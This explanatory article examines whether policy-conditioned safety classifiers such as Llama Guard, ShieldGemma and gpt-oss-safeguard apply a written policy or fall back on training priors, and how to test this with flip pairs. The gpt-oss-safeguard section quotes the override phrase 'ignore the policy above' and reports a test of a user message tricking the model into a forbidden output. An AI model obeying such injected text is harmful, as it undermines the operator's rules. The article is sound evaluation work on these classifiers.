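# Do policy-conditioned safety classifiers follow the written policy or their training?

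## What it means for a classifier to follow a policy

A safety classifier is a program that takes in a piece of content and returns a verdict of violation or no violation. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen what users type before it reaches the language model, and often another to screen the reply before the user sees it. Social networks and marketplaces run classifiers on posts, listings and images. The operator of the service decides how to act on a verdict, and may block the item, show it to fewer people or send it to a human moderator. Large services tend to use several classifiers in sequence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company does this in areas like biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content that touches on the subject, and a slower one then judges that content more carefully.

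A policy is what content can violate. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for policy-conditioned classifiers, represents a policy as a set P = {r₁, …, r_K} of K rules in ordinary language. A rule is one separately stated prohibition, permission or exception. Real policies mix all three. For example, Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services* policy, which applies on Facebook and Instagram, prohibits attempts to sell alcohol, exempts legitimate retailers from that prohibition, and permits people to argue about whether hard drugs should be legal.

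### Inferring a policy and reading one

A conventional classifier is not given any of this text. People apply the policy to thousands of examples, labeling each one safe or unsafe, and the developer trains a model on the labels. OpenAI explains that the model has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. This works rather well, and the resulting classifiers are fast and cheap to run. But the policy now exists only as numbers inside the model, so if the operator wants a different one, someone has to gather new labels and train again. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note in *CoPE*, a paper on a classifier from the company Zentropi, that platforms often end up training a separate model for each policy.

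The labels usually follow a taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories with definitions. For example, the controlled substances entry in *X-Guard* (2025), a paper on a multilingual moderation system, bars a model from encouraging or assisting people to traffic in or use them. It lists cannabis alongside illegal drugs, tobacco and alcohol, but allows general information about the substances. A developer who labels data by an entry like that will mark most offers of cannabis as unsafe, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

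A policy-conditioned classifier takes content and a written policy as input and judges the content against the policy. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard all accept some form of written policy, though they differ considerably in how freely an operator can write it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and a few short examples near the boundary. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without changing the model.

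Saying that a classifier "reads" a policy implies that the policy's text is part of its input and that its verdict depends on that text in the right way. The first is true of every policy-conditioned classifier by construction, but the construction doesn't guarantee the second. These classifiers are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to judge safety, often on data labelled under some taxonomy, and they can in principle ignore most of their input.

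### One post, two policies

Suppose a shop posts this: "Tested flower, sealed, $35 an eighth. Pick up today at our store, 21 and over with ID. Licensed retailer."

Offering marijuana for sale is a violation on a general social network. Meta prohibits any attempt to buy, sell, trade, gift or ask for marijuana, and it makes an exception for legitimate shops selling alcohol and tobacco but not cannabis. A dispensary may post about its business if only adults can see the post and it offers nothing for sale. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* confirms that the ban covers retailers as well as private sellers, and that the company enforces it across countries regardless of local law.

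Now suppose the same post appears on a forum that a licensed cannabis shop runs for its customers. The forum's policy might be based on the law that governs the shop. In California, retailers may sell cannabis goods that have passed testing to adults 21 and over and to medical patients 18 and over, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control. The *content guidelines for businesses* of Weedmaps, an online cannabis marketplace, similarly require advertised items to comply with state or provincial and local rules. Leaving medical patients aside, suppose the forum's policy allows licensed retailers to offer tested cannabis to adults 21 and over, and prohibits offers of cannabis by anyone else and offers of any other illegal drug. The post does not violate this policy.

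The same post can break one policy and comply with another, so the correct verdict depends on both the content and the policy, v = f(content, policy). A test that stores one "true" label per item leaves out the policy.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a benchmark for image classifiers. Three models record facts about each image, such as whether cannabis is visible or whether somebody is consuming a substance, without judging whether the image is acceptable. A majority vote settles disagreements. Each policy is a logical formula over the recorded facts. The formula for a family-friendly social network blocks an image if it shows hard drugs, cannabis or tobacco. The formula for regions where cannabis is legal blocks an image only if it shows hard drugs. The first formula therefore blocks a photograph of a sealed jar of cannabis and the second allows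 it, although the recorded facts are the same.

The same catalogue has a policy for an online pharmacy, which blocks hard drugs and any act of consumption. This policy allows the jar but blocks a picture of a man drinking a beer, which the family-friendly network accepts. The policies therefore do not fall in a simple order from strict to lenient. To follow all three, a classifier has to recognize which rule applies, because becoming more or less sensitive to drugs in general would not be enough. The same is true of other kinds of content. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a policy that permits sexual content, under which images that a stricter policy flagged become acceptable.

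Some content should get the same verdict under many different policies. All six drug policies in the catalogue that Song and colleagues wrote block hard drugs, and an offer of heroin would violate both of the policies above. Catching such content is important, but it doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the written policy.

Careful readers also have to be able to agree on the correct verdict. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their classifier only on policies for which independent labels agreed with an F1 score (explained below) of at least 0.9. Even when a formula computes the label, people can disagree about what an image shows. People who judged Song and colleagues' benchmark images blind matched the computed labels 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. So when a classifier departs from the expected verdict in one case out of ten, the reason may be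 that the verdict is open to dispute, rather than that the classifier failed to follow the policy.

### Why a right verdict can prove little

Two hypothetical classifiers receive the cannabis post. The first applies whatever rule it is given. The second has learned from its training data that drug sales are bad, and its verdicts on them do not depend on the policy.

| | General network's policy | Shop forum's policy |
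|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |
| Classifier that applies the rule | Violation | No violation |
| Classifier that learned "drug sales are bad" | Violation | Violation |

The two classifiers give the same answers in the first column, and more posts would not help tell them apart. Both would score perfectly on a thousand offers of cannabis, cocaine and stolen pills judged under the general network's policy. A single post in the second column distinguishes them, because the policy there differs from what was learned in training.

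The second classifier is driven by a training prior, which is a learned tendency to judge content a certain way whatever the supplied policy says. Zhang and colleagues write of "pretrained safety priors", and Chakrabarti and colleagues of "cultural heuristics", such as treating a post as hate speech because of the words in it or the groups it mentions. A classifier also needs a great deal of learned knowledge to apply any policy. For example, it has to know that "flower" and "an eighth" in the post above refer to cannabis, which a reasonable policy would not spell out. Using this knowledge to understand what the post offers does not involve a training prior unless the classifier has also learned to treat such offers as forbidden regardless of the policy.

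A prior is harmful only in some cases. When it agrees with the policy, the verdict is right. When the policy is vague, the classifier has little else to go on. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a rule against "offensive content about protected groups", which a model can apply by general impression. They contrast this with a rule that prohibits carefully defined calls for violence against members of a specific list of groups. If the list is unusual, general impressions will give wrong answers.

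A classifier can also depart from a policy by allowing content that the policy prohibits. Song and colleagues wrote one of their policies for communities that keep religious dietary law, and it blocks pictures of pork and alcoholic drinks. Hardly any safety taxonomy lists roast pork as a harm, so a classifier relying on its prior would allow a picture of it. That error would be a missed violation, unlike the false alarm on the cannabis forum.

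A more radical remedy is to write policies about things that no training set contains. Zhang and colleagues rewrite a third of their policies in terms of fictional concepts, which each policy defines, so that the classifier cannot rely on familiarity with existing taxonomies. Such policies are also harder to understand, so a failure on one may mean that the classifier fell back on its training or only that it misunderstood the definitions. A failure on the cannabis post is easier to interpret because the forum's policy is short and plain, which leaves few explanations for a verdict of "violation" other than reliance on training.

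### Precision, recall and F1

Most published results consist of three numbers, which a small example can explain. Suppose the shop's forum has 100 posts. Twenty are offers of cannabis by licensed retailers, five are offers of other illegal drugs, and 75 are conversation. The 25 drug offers violate the general network's policy. A classifier flags 20 posts, of which 18 are drug offers (14 of cannabis, 4 of other drugs) and 2 are harmless conversation.

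Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flagged, 18 out of 25, or 72%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 80%. A low value of either one lowers F1, so a classifier cannot score well by flagging every post or by flagging only the most obvious violation.

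The operator now switches to the forum's own policy, but the classifier, still relying on its prior, flags the same 20 posts. Only the five offers of other drugs are still violations, and the classifier flags four of them. Precision drops to 20% and F1 to 32%, while recall rises from 72% to 80%. An operator who watched only recall, as people worried about missed harms tend to do, would conclude that the new policy was working slightly better than the old one.

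A single F1 figure can also make a classifier look better than it is in other ways. On one half of the benchmark by Song and colleagues, which has 500 cases to block and 500 to pass, a small general-purpose model called Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an F1 of 65.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was only 50.0%. Together, the two figures imply that it flagged about 97% of the cases. A program that flagged every image would have reached an F1 of 66.7%.

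A large gap between precision and recall is also hard to interpret because it can have more than one cause. Chakrabarti and colleagues, who make a rival product, report that Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier with a built-in taxonomy, raised no false alarms on sexual content but missed more than half of the violations (precision 100%, recall 43%, F1 60%). It may be bad at recognising sexual content, or it may recognise it well but apply a narrower definition from its own training. To tell which, we have to compare its verdicts on the same item under policies that disagree about that item. The flip pairs used in later tests are based on this idea.

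### What an operator stands to lose

The question is whether a classifier's verdict changes when an operator edits the policy in a way that changes the correct verdict. The answer may differ between classifiers, and between edits to the same classifier's policy.

Developers of these classifiers say that operators can change the verdicts by changing the written policy. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss-safeguard that they can update or test policies "instantly without retraining the entire model", and Chakrabarti and colleagues say much the same of their own classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts its internal classifier on stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This approach makes sense only if the classifier's verdicts change with the policy.

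This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard takes more time and computing power. A forum might accept these drawbacks in order to write its own rules, but it loses that benefit if the classifier applies somebody else's taxonomy.

Staff may also take a while to notice this failure. Suppose the shop's forum starts with the general network's policy and later adds the permission for licensed retailers. The staff believe they have changed the rule, but the classifier keeps removing the listings. If they tighten a rule instead, the failure is even harder to notice, because few people complain about a post that stayed up.

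OpenAI suggests running a revised policy through the classifier before launch to see how it will label content, but this test can also mislead. If the labels barely change, the edit may affect very few posts, or the classifier may have ignored it. The operator can tell which only if the trial includes some posts whose labels a person has already determined should change.

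## How Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard take in a policy

An operator can put any policy in the prompt of any of these three classifiers. Whether that policy changes the verdicts depends largely on the policies used to train the model. Meta trained Llama Guard on a category list that varied in length, and Google trained ShieldGemma on a few fixed definitions. OpenAI has published little about the policies it used to train gpt-oss-safeguard.

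### Llama Guard: a list of categories

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: a numbered list of categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, the conversation itself, and the output format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3, on a second line. An operator who wants a score can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word.

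Meta built the training data from prompts that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. One of Meta's own models wrote replies, and Meta's red team labeled both prompts and replies under a six-category taxonomy. This produced 13,997 labeled pairs, three quarters of which were used for training. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts in criminal planning, 566 in controlled substances, and 89 in suicide and self-harm.

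If every training prompt had contained the same six categories, the model could have learned to ignore them, so Inan and colleagues varied the list. For some examples, they removed a random number of the categories that the example did not violate and kept the label. For others, they removed every category that the example violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorize which number meant drugs.

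In the relabeled examples, a request for help making an illegal drug is unsafe when the policy's list includes controlled substances and safe when it leaves them out. The two versions form a flip pair, meaning one item judged under two policies that require opposite verdicts. So Llama Guard had some training in following the policy even when the content alone would suggest a different verdict.

But Llama Guard was trained on only one kind of policy edit, the removal of a whole category. The cannabis shop from the earlier example needs a different kind. If the staff delete the controlled substances category, the classifier should stop flagging their listings, but it should also stop flagging offers of cocaine. To allow cannabis but still flag cocaine, they have to rewrite the category's description, and Inan and colleagues report no training examples in which rewriting a description changed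 the label.

Removing categories from the policy during training may also have taught the model to depart from the written text in some cases. The criminal planning category covers crimes that don't fall under any other category. Once the drug category is removed, a literal reader might conclude that making illegal drugs counts as criminal planning, but the relabeling procedure marks the example "safe". A model trained this way learns that deleting a topic's category permits the topic, which is probably what most operators want, though it doesn't quite match the remaining text.

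### What the first Llama Guard showed on other taxonomies

Meta claimed in 2023 that users could adapt Llama Guard to a new taxonomy through the prompt alone. The main test used a public set of 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labeled under its own moderation categories. Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes how precision changes as an operator lowers the threshold to catch more violations. A perfect classifier scores 1.

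Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own six categories in the prompt. With OpenAI's categories instead, it scored 0.847 zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding two to four examples for each category (few-shot prompting) raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service. On ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real user messages, Llama Guard scored 0.626 zero-shot, and OpenAI's service scored 0.588.

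Inan and colleagues conclude that adapting the classifier through the prompt is effective. The scores are good for a classifier that was not trained on either dataset, but they are weak evidence that it follows a written policy. Replacing the wrong policy with the right one raised the score by only 0.010. The two policies' categories overlap heavily, so a classifier that ignored the new ones would have scored almost as well.

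AUPRC also depends only on how the classifier ranks the items. If a classifier scores every permitted cannabis listing 0.8 and every offer of cocaine 0.9, its AUPRC is perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag everything. An operator who has just relaxed a rule cares about the verdicts at the threshold in use.

The researchers tried to compare Llama Guard with its base model, Llama 2 7B, which might have shown whether safety training made the model better or worse at using an unfamiliar policy. But without further training, Llama 2 7B gave only malformed answers, so they set its score to zero. Llama Guard did need fewer examples to learn new labels. After training on 20% of the ToxicChat examples, it performed about as well as Llama 2 7B did after training on all of them. This is useful to an operator who can retrain the model, but a written policy is meant to make retraining unnecessary.

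### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Meta then based Llama Guard's categories on a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on 11 categories, and Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page lists 14 for the next version.

One user had trouble getting Llama Guard 2 to apply categories outside its list. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, celmore25 described a policy with two categories, one against politics and the other against engaging with competitors of the bank JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asked about savings rates and then about doing the same with Goldman Sachs, but the classifier kept returning "safe".

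A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the company had used synthetic training data to make Llama Guard 2 more adaptable, and that the model now did better on the taxonomies of public moderation datasets. The team member added that its generalization to custom categories far from the usual ones "could still be limited", and reported a small experiment in which the probability of "unsafe" was 0.020 under the original policy. The probability rose to 0.148 when the policy also prohibited mentioning competitors and named Goldman Sachs as a possible competitor. It reached 0.202 when a line after the conversation explicitly stated that the customer was engaging with a competitor.

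Each edit moved the score in the right direction, but none came close to changing the verdict. The last figure can't be explained by the model not knowing about banks, because the added line supplied the answer. The example shows that a classifier can respond to the text of a policy and still give the wrong verdict, but it covers only one conversation and an old model, so it doesn't establish how often such failures happen. The Meta employee first suggested fine-tuning the model on the custom taxonomy.

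Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and classifies text and images together. On its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page, Meta provides a template with a slot for the categories and invites developers to customize the descriptions to adapt the model's behavior. The default list has 14 entries, from violent crimes (S1) to code interpreter abuse (S14). In its shortest form, the list contains only the category names, so a classifier that receives "S2: Non-Violent Crimes" has to get the definition from its training.

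The longer descriptions also differ between official pages. Under non-violent crimes, Meta's template gives "creating or trafficking narcotics" as an example of a drug crime, while NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's documentation, gives "creating or using regulated substances". NVIDIA's wording covers cannabis more clearly. If the verdicts come mainly from the training labels, it makes little difference which version an operator pastes in.

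Meta's developers tested Llama Guard 4 on an in-house set, where it caught between 41% and 69% of violating replies, depending on the kind of input, and wrongly flagged between 3% and 11% of acceptable ones. They left out competing classifiers because those are usually not aligned with "the specific safety policy that this classifier was trained on". This is a fair reason not to rank products against each other, but it also suggests that the developers thought of the classifier as having one policy. Otherwise, they could have given Llama Guard 4 a competitor's policy and tested it on the competitor's data, much as Inan and colleagues did in 2023.

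*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* describes the whole Llama Guard family as trained and evaluated within a single policy space. This is too strong for the first version, which Meta tested on two outside taxonomies, but it reasonably describes the published figures for Llama Guard 4.

### ShieldGemma: one definition at a time

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that contains one policy definition instead of a list. The prompt includes a statement that the model is a policy expert, the content to be judged, a principle such as "No Hate Speech" with its definition, and a question about whether the content violates that principle. The model's answer has to start with "Yes" or "No".

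The classifier's score comes from the probabilities of those two words:

p = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) ÷ (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood that the model assigns to a word, T is a temperature and α is a small constant that expresses uncertainty. In the published tests T was 1 and α was 0, so the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Setting α to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.70, and larger values of α or T move the score closer to 0.5. The prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning after the answer, but that reasoning can't affect the score, which comes from the first word.

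To apply several rules, an operator runs the classifier once for each. Zeng, Liu and colleagues take the highest score across the runs, so one "Yes" is enough to flag the content. An exception written into one rule therefore has no effect on the others. If the cannabis shop adds an exception for licensed retailers to its drug rule, a high score on a separate run for dangerous content would still block the listing. The operator would have to write the exception into every definition that might apply.

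Google generated most of ShieldGemma's training data with language models, then selected 15,000 examples and had three people rate each one. It used 10,500 of them for training, to match the number used for the first Llama Guard. The examples covered six kinds of harm, each with its own definition. To make the classifier fairer, Google also created examples by swapping identity terms in the content (one nationality for another, say) and keeping the label. It describes no examples in which the content stayed the same but a changed definition reversed the label, so ShieldGemma seems to have been trained less than Llama Guard on changing policies.

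Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested ShieldGemma on the OpenAI moderation set with OpenAI's category definitions instead of Google's. The 9-billion-parameter model reached an AUPRC of 0.907, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's service and 0.847 for the first Llama Guard. OpenAI's definitions included self-harm, which has no separate category in Google's taxonomy, although Google's definition of dangerous content mentions instructions for suicide. The result shows that ShieldGemma works with definitions written by someone else. However, they did not report a score with Google's definitions on the same texts, so we can't tell how much the change of policy contributed. They also report F1 at the best threshold for each dataset, which an operator who has just written a new policy can't find because they have no labeled posts.

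Google warns in its *ShieldGemma model card* that the classifier is "highly sensitive" to the user's description of the safety principles and may behave unpredictably where the language is ambiguous. A classifier can be sensitive to wording without following the policy closely, because it can change its verdicts for the wrong reasons, such as a definition getting longer. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an independent audit of several moderation systems on reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang (2026) found that explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

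### ShieldGemma 2 and a revealing comparison

ShieldGemma 2 judges images. Its unusually firm prompt tells the model to follow the specific language of the policy and add no outside interpretation. Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, say that users can write their own policies, but they list as a limitation that they fine-tuned the model for only three: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence. An instruction to follow the text can have little effect if the same three texts appear throughout training, because a model that has memorized them would do as well in training as one that reads them.

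Their evaluation also used Google's three policies, but it included a useful test of a rival, LlavaGuard, an image classifier with its own safety taxonomy. The researchers ran LlavaGuard twice on the same images, once with its original policy and once with Google's. Google had about 500 images for each policy. By Google's labels, 39% of the sexual set and 32% of the violence set were violations.

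The published precision and recall imply that LlavaGuard flagged about 76% of images in the sexual set under its original policy and about 57% under Google's. In the violence set, the share fell only from about 87% to 80%, although 32% should have been flagged. The supplied policy therefore influenced the verdicts, but only slightly for violence.

A training prior is one explanation, but probably not the only one. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, also flagged about 80% of the images when given Google's violence policy. That policy prohibits "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", and both models may have used a lower threshold than the one behind Google's labels. The prompt template also changed along with the policy, so part of LlavaGuard's improvement may have come from the new format.

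### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning before the verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two classifiers, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI fine-tuned them from its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both write out their reasoning before they give a verdict.

*CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing method, describes the official input format for gpt-oss-safeguard, in which a system message sets the reasoning effort, a developer message holds the policy, and a user message holds the content. The policy can be long, contain several rules with exceptions, and specify the labels the model should return. OpenAI advertises this as "bring your own policy" and lets operators choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

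Putting the policy in the developer message and the post in the user message is supposed to protect the policy. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models to obey developer messages over user messages when the two conflict, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), so a post that contains "ignore the policy above" should not override the policy. In one test, a developer message forbade the model to output a certain phrase and a user message tried to trick it into doing so. The larger safeguard model resisted in 78.9% of cases, compared with 90.9% for its base model. Fine-tuning for safety judgments appears to have made the model somewhat easier to manipulate, but OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the figures may not carry over to classification.

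OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner, an internal tool whose approach gpt-oss-safeguard implements, with reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The task was to label content under a policy, and the reward depended on matching human experts' judgments.

This method could teach a model to apply whatever policy it receives if the training policies vary enough that memorized answers fail. If they were mostly versions of OpenAI's own rules, the model could also get rewards by learning those rules. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used or whether any contradicted each other.

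An operator can learn more from gpt-oss-safeguard's visible reasoning than from a bare "unsafe" or a number. If the reasoning cites a ban on cannabis that isn't in the shop's policy, the staff have a good clue about what went wrong. But OpenAI did not train the reasoning directly, and warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. The model might also cite the right rule but reach its verdict on some other basis.

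### Multi-policy accuracy

OpenAI's main test of the new models supplied several policies at once and required a verdict on each text under every policy. Multi-policy accuracy is the share of texts for which all the verdicts match the reference labels. A model that judges a post correctly under policies on hate and self-harm but wrongly under one on drugs gets no credit for that post.

The table gives OpenAI's results, along with F1 scores on the two public datasets that Meta and Google had used.

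| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

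A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy, because the metric requires the model to get every policy right. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right 47% of the time. With ten policies, a similar score would correspond to about 93% on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't convert the scores into accuracy per policy. It also doesn't report the score of a program that always answers "no violation", which could be quite high if most texts break none of the rules.

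The comparison with the base models is more informative, because the same test was used for both models in each pair. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller model's by 11.5. The smaller model scored only 0.4 points higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model at the time. Without a sample size or margin of error, that difference is best treated as a tie.

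The fine-tuned models may have scored higher because they got better at applying written rules or because they learned how OpenAI's experts label content. Either could raise the score if the test policies resembled the training policies, and OpenAI does not identify the policies in either set. A test on held-out policies from other organizations, with content labeled by people using those policies, would help separate the two explanations.

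The public datasets do not settle this either. For the moderation set, which OpenAI had labeled in 2022, the company supplied its current internal policies and adapted one to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it used a short prompt based on some of its internal policies. In both cases, a model that had learned OpenAI's general approach to safety would do well even if the prompt had little effect on its answers. Fine-tuning also made less difference on these datasets, between 2.5 and 4.2 points.

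Multi-policy accuracy does not show whether verdicts depend on the text of the policy. OpenAI tested each text under several policies, but policies on different subjects rarely conflict. A post with a racial slur violates the hate policy and complies with the drug policy, and a conventional classifier with one output for each subject could get both right without being given either policy. To test whether the text of the drug policy matters, OpenAI would have had to judge the same post under two drug policies, one that prohibits it and one that permits it. Its report has no result of this kind.

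### Successors and newer designs

These three families seem to have changed little since. In March 2026, Meta still called Llama Guard 4 its latest safeguard model. In August, Google's ShieldGemma overview listed only the two versions described above, and OpenAI's page for gpt-oss-safeguard mentioned no successor.

Other developers have started to train classifiers on varying policies. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for text and images with a default taxonomy of more than 80 types of risk. Operators can use all or part of the taxonomy, narrow or widen existing rules, or add new ones. The training data include different versions of the policy and "counterfactual labels", presumably the labels that the same content would get under a different policy. Such training could prepare a classifier for the edit the cannabis shop needs, which keeps a category but moves its boundary.

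*AdaGuard* (2026) judges the recorded behavior of AI agents against user-defined policies and has no fixed list of categories. Each policy is a series of rules, with identifiers that have no meaning outside that policy. The model returns an analysis followed by the identifiers of the rules that the agent broke. AdaGuard goes further than the first Llama Guard, which shuffled its category numbers, because the rules themselves vary from one input to the next. The version with 4 billion parameters judged 89.3% of cases correctly on the AdaptiveSafety benchmark and 71.8% on DynaBench.

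## Building a test that separates reading from habit

To find out whether a classifier follows its written policy, a tester keeps the content fixed, edits the policy, and compares the new verdicts with the ones the edited policy requires. Most of the work comes before the classifier runs, because a careless edit can make a classifier that follows the policy appear to ignore it, or the reverse.

The cannabis shop's forum can serve as the test case. Suppose its policy has three sentences: "Members may not offer cannabis for sale. Members may not offer cocaine, heroin or stolen medicines for sale. The forum allows anything that no rule prohibits."

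### Choosing the edit

The table lists six kinds of edit, a post that each one affects, and what three idealized classifiers would do. The text-follower and the prior-driven classifier come from the earlier cannabis example. The erratic classifier responds to changes in wording but not to their meaning.

| Edit | Example and affected post | Text-follower | Prior-driven | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
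| Delete a rule | Remove the ban on cannabis; a licensed shop offers some | Stops flagging | Keeps flagging | Either |
| Permit what the policy prohibited | Replace the ban with "Licensed shops may offer cannabis for sale"; the same offer | Stops flagging | Keeps flagging | Either |
| Narrow a definition | Define an offer as a post that states a price; a shop says it has cannabis in stock but gives no price | Stops flagging | Keeps flagging | Either |
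| Change a number | Lower the minimum age for buyers from 25 to 23; a shop offers cannabis to anyone aged 23 or over | Stops flagging | Keeps flagging | Either |
| Add an unfamiliar rule | Prohibit posts that name a day of the week; a member announces a picnic on Tuesday | Starts flagging | Keeps passing | Either |
| Reword without changing the meaning | Replace "may not" with "must not"; any post | Same verdict | Same verdict | Either |

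Deleting a rule is the easiest edit to automate. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) did this in *LPG*, a paper on a fast policy-conditioned classifier. They took items that violated a policy, removed only the rules each item broke, and changed the correct verdict to "safe". Writing an explicit permission takes more work, but it directly contradicts what the classifier learned in training, so if the classifier still flags the post, that is stronger evidence that it isn't following the written policy.

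Narrowing a definition or changing a number keeps the subject in the policy and moves only the line between what is allowed and what is prohibited. A classifier can't judge cases affected by these edits correctly just by checking whether the policy has a rule about cannabis. The numbers should be unusual. Many laws set a minimum age of 18 or 21, so a classifier might apply those ages correctly from memory, but it's unlikely to have learned a minimum age of 23 for buying cannabis.

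The picnic post tests for missed violations. If every edit in the test relaxed the policy, a classifier that became more lenient whenever the text changed would score well. Some edits should therefore prohibit things the old policy allowed.

Rewording the policy exposes the erratic classifier but can't distinguish the other two. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that a classifier that ignores the policy would pass a rewording test perfectly. They tested general language models as judges of whether AI agents had complied with a safety policy, combining rewording with edits that made the policy stricter or more lenient. A test needs both kinds of edit because a good classifier must respond to changes in meaning but not in style.

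Real classifiers will follow the written policy in some cases and their training in others. One might follow the text on alcohol but fall back on its training for hard drugs, so it's worth reporting results separately for each subject and each kind of edit.

### Fixing the correct verdicts in advance

The tester should write down the correct verdict for every item under every version of the policy before seeing any output. Otherwise, failures are easy to explain away. For example, if the classifier flags a permitted offer, someone may notice that the post never says the cannabis was tested and decide that the flag was correct.

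One way to do this is to record the relevant facts about each post, such as what it offers, who is selling and who may buy, and then apply each version of the policy to those facts. Song and colleagues used formulas to do this for their image benchmark. For a few hundred forum posts, two people can work separately by hand and keep the posts they agree on under both versions.

Getting both versions right is demanding. Human checkers matched about 90% of the computed labels in the benchmark by Song and colleagues. If their mistakes under different policies were independent, they would get both verdicts right for only about 80% of flip pairs. So a classifier that gets 75% of these pairs right may be close to the limit the labels allow.

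With a reworded policy, the correct verdicts stay the same only if the meaning does, and that also needs checking. Weng and colleagues had three people compare each rewrite with the original on six points:

- the force of the rule ("must" or "should");
- the behavior it covers;
- the exceptions;
- who has to show that an exception applies;
- the default verdict when the facts are uncertain;
- how serious a risk has to be before it counts.

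They accepted a rewrite only if all three people judged that it preserved all six. About 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

Even so, one of their examples of an equivalent policy seems doubtful. The original clause says that an agent must not share "private information" without "verified authorization", and the rewrite prohibits disclosing "confidential data" without "confirmed consent". A company's price list can be confidential without being anyone's private information, and a manager can authorize a disclosure to which the customer never consented. A classifier that gave different verdicts under the two clauses might therefore be reading them correctly. It would be better to write equivalent policies by changing the grammar and keeping the key nouns.

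The tester also has to decide in advance how to count answers that contain no usable verdict. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often failed to answer in the required format. When they left out the malformed answers, rewriting the policy changed the model's verdicts 7.6 percentage points more often than repeating an identical run did. When they counted every malformed answer to a rewritten policy as a changed verdict, the difference was 26.6 points. Both methods are defensible, so a report should give both figures or state which method the tester chose beforehand.

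### Other explanations for a wrong verdict

Sometimes another rule still covers the content. Suppose the forum's second rule had banned "any other illegal drug" instead of naming cocaine and heroin. After the staff delete the cannabis rule, a reader who considers cannabis an illegal drug could reasonably flag the post under the second rule. This could happen often in the benchmark by Song and colleagues, because each prompt contains seven policies on different subjects and the correct verdict is "violation" if any of them blocks the image. For example, a photograph of a cannabis jar with a phone number on the label stays blocked under a privacy policy even when the drug policy allows cannabis.

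The tester can avoid this by working out the correct verdict from the whole edited policy and dropping any pair in which the verdict doesn't change. It also helps to have the classifier return the violated rule, as Song and colleagues and Li and colleagues do. If the classifier returns the privacy rule, the tester has probably overlooked the phone number.

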